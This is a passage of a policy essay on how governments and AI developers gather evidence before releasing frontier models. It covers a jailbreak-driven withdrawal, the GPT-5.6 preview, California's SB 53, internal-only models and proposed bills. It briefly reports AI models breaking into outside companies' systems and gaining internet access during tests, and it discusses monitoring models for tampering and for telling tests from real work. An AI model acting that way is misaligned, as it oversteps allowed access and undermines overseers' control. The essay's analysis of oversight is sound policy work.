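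The comparison covers only one technique, though, and officials also had to consider techniques nobody had found yet. Before the launch, testers inside and outside Anthropic had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a prompt that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. If they spent 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. A gang of 25 people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in a week. This estimate is crude because criminals may be more or less skilled than the testers, but it means that a serious failure could occur soon after release even if thousands of hours of testing had found none.

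That argument would also justify withdrawing almost any strong model, as Anthropic complained at the time. A government that acts on it needs to say how many hours of testing would be enough, and this one never did. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he cited in his letter Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. He also wrote on X that the two weeks of joint work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Another developer could not work out from either statement what its own model would have to do.

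The most useful public evidence came from Anthropic's repair. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests but gave no figure. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. If so, officials withdrew a model whose original safeguards their own testers rated highly. It would help to know whether CAISI tested those original safeguards before or after the order.

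The return of Mythos 5 could have served as a small experiment. A set of American organisations got the model back on 26 June, while other partners waited. Officials could have counted how many critical flaws each group repaired in the meantime. The result would have been weak, because officials chose the first group and the gap was short. But the count would have taken little effort and given some idea of what defenders lose during a withdrawal.

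Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, have since begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It covers how much the technique adds to tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would have scored close to zero on the first of these. Officials could use scores on such a scale to trigger withdrawal, provided someone other than the developer does the scoring.

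Transformer thought the government should have the power to block dangerous models but called this use of it arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block releases, on the basis of a statute and technical facts. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. An emergency order could, for example, lapse after 14 days unless officials publish the finding behind it, with dangerous details removed. The June order had no end date, so only the government could decide when it had enough evidence.

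### What the GPT-5.6 preview could have measured

Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff officials would approve access "customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's cyber and science offices. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already been showing the government the model for a month and had not expected officials to approve each customer.

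OpenAI's twenty partners generated enough use to answer the company's question about normal work. Suppose the partners' security staff had marked 2,000 requests as legitimate and Sol's safeguards had blocked 60. The rate of wrongful blocks would be 3 per cent, and chance alone would shift that estimate by less than one percentage point either way. Requests from the same firm resemble one another, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger. By running the same requests through its older GPT-5.5, OpenAI could also have measured how many blocks came from Sol's stricter safeguards.

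Officials could then have set a limit in advance, such as 5 per cent, above which OpenAI would have to adjust the safeguards before general release. Instead, they told OpenAI that they supported a wider launch unless the additional testing raised concerns. A company can't plan for that condition, and a later developer can't use it as a precedent. The preview ended after thirteen days with a public release, but outsiders didn't learn which results satisfied the reviewers or which would have kept the model in preview.

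OpenAI published a good deal about the model itself. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack without help. That result supported a limited release more than an indefinite block. OpenAI followed the process but publicly objected that it keeps the best tools from defenders and others. The objection is fair if officials learn nothing from the preview. It would be weaker if they had used the thirteen days to decide how many legitimate requests a safeguard may block, because later releases could then have moved faster.

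In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these interventions add up to a licensing system without a law behind it, and that OpenAI agreed to the preview knowing what had happened to Anthropic. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Pressure can make a voluntary system work like a compulsory one, but it produces worse evidence, because a developer that fears retaliation will try to please officials and has no fixed list of records to keep.

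### California asks for disclosure and leaves release alone

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model, but it doesn't restrict who can access a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

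SB 53 doesn't limit use, so it can't cut off evidence the way a strict first stage can. Developers have to obey it, and it covers faults that appear only when millions of people use a model. Its weakness is that it doesn't require developers to answer specific questions, so two developers can describe the same risk in different terms and leave officials unable to combine their answers.

The state also receives incident reports without data on how much each model was used. If one developer reports four incidents and another reports one, the first may have a more dangerous model, ten times as many users or better monitoring. Federal crash reports on driverless cars also lacked usage data. Officials also cannot judge the law by comparing California with a state that has no such law, because a developer usually sells the same model in both.

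Singer, Ziosi and colleagues assessed California's SB 53 in November, about a year after it passed. They found that models had now been documented exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission, dangers that had previously been hypothetical. They call the law a critical first step, but think California still needs to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that improves itself. California was also still working out how detailed developers' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by importance. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53.

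These findings are more about what to repair than what officials have learned, which is unsurprising after so short a time. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised incident summary until January 2027. Singer's group knows the law well but is close to the people the law affects. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

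California may learn too little about AI incidents because the law defines them narrowly. The definition mostly covers death, injury, catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, nobody was hurt and the cause was a configuration error, so the law probably didn't require a report. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins anyway. If it hadn't, officials would have missed some of the year's best evidence about loss of control. California could fix this by requiring companies to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not it caused harm.

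The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A violation costs at most $1 million, about seven hours of revenue for a developer that takes in $100 million a month. The fine may deter a firm that worries about its reputation, but a firm with a seriously damaging report to hide would find it cheap. Even so, SB 53 is the only one of these arrangements that already requires developers to give evidence to somebody outside the company on a schedule.

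### Models that never leave the company

All of these arrangements work best once a developer wants to release a model. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

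Limiting a model to the company's own employees is safer against misuse than general release. Criminals can't use a model that only employees can reach. The company knows every user, can record every session, and can switch the model off without cutting off a hospital or bank that relies on it. If a few thousand employees reveal a fault, the company can fix it before it harms anyone outside.

Keeping a model internal may not prevent the worst accidents, since they may not need an outside user. Employees can give an internal model access to the company's code, its security systems and the training of the next model, none of which a customer would be allowed to touch. The break-ins by Claude models happened during testing, and OpenAI paused training for eleven days in September after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't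 make it safe. Withholding a model also leaves outside defenders without it and gives the company an advantage that nobody else can examine.

Internal use can produce plenty of evidence, and for some questions it is the best source. A company with 5,000 employees who each run 20 sessions a day reaches a million sessions in ten days. Those sessions would be weak evidence about ordinary office workers, but they could show how often a model exceeds its permissions or tampers with its monitoring, since staff give it the kind of work in which that could happen. Only the company would have these records unless someone outside it had a right to them.

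Executive Order 14409 gives nobody such a right. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, but the 30 days of access come before a planned release to trusted partners, so they never start if the developer plans no such release. Officials who make release slower or less predictable therefore give developers another reason to keep a model internal, outside the review. SB 53 does better, because it requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, though, and nobody has to check them. Outside evaluators such as METR can check more, but only while the company gives them access.

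OpenAI has written something like a staged permission for itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Both reviews are well timed. A regulator could build on them by requiring the developer to notify it at the first review, so that government access begins before the model has any powerful internal role.

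### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in Congress would give some of this a legal basis. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law. They would not override stronger state laws, so California would keep receiving its reports.

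The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator can learn before it writes any, but only if it has the data. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it is the closest to drug regulation. It would give developers the strongest reason to finish their tests, but also the strongest reason to keep a model in-house if it might fail.

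The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would deal with internal models more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time held, the length of task that leading models can complete would grow about 32-fold in that time. The duties to keep records and report incidents should start sooner, because officials will need a baseline from before the rest of the law applies.

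Whichever bill advances, its drafters should include the power that American courts found missing in 2020, so that the regulator can admit similar applicants at different times and compare them. They should also require the regulator to publish the result that opens each stage. Without those provisions, even a regulator with a firm legal basis could repeat the GPT-5.6 preview.

### Amodei's wait before the next model

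In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait applies at the right point, because it would cover a model that no customer ever sees, but whether it produces evidence depends on what happens during it. Suppose evaluators give the model 10,000 long research tasks in 75 days and it never tries to interfere with its monitoring. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 3 attempts per 10,000 tasks. If staff then run 100,000 such tasks a month, a model at that bound would make 30 attempts a month. Those clean runs can't rule that out, so evaluators would also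 have to plant attempts and measure how many the monitoring catches. If the model can tell a test from real work, the clean runs may be very weak evidence of how it behaves in real work.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He has a point, since a large developer can afford resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But the wait itself would set back the leading developers most, because they have much stronger models to put to work. At METR's rate, the length of task that the best models can complete grows about 1.5-fold in 60 days and 1.8-fold in 90, so a developer that waited alone would fall noticeably behind. That is a good reason to bind every leading developer, as Amodei proposes to do by law.

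A fixed wait has the same fault as a permission that widens on a set date, because a developer that did nothing for 90 days could still go ahead on day 91. The law should end the wait when the evaluators deliver a complete report and the results meet a limit set beforehand. If both happen by day 40, the developer should be able to go ahead then. If the developer has withheld records, the wait should continue. If the evaluators are late, they should have to publish the reason and a new date.
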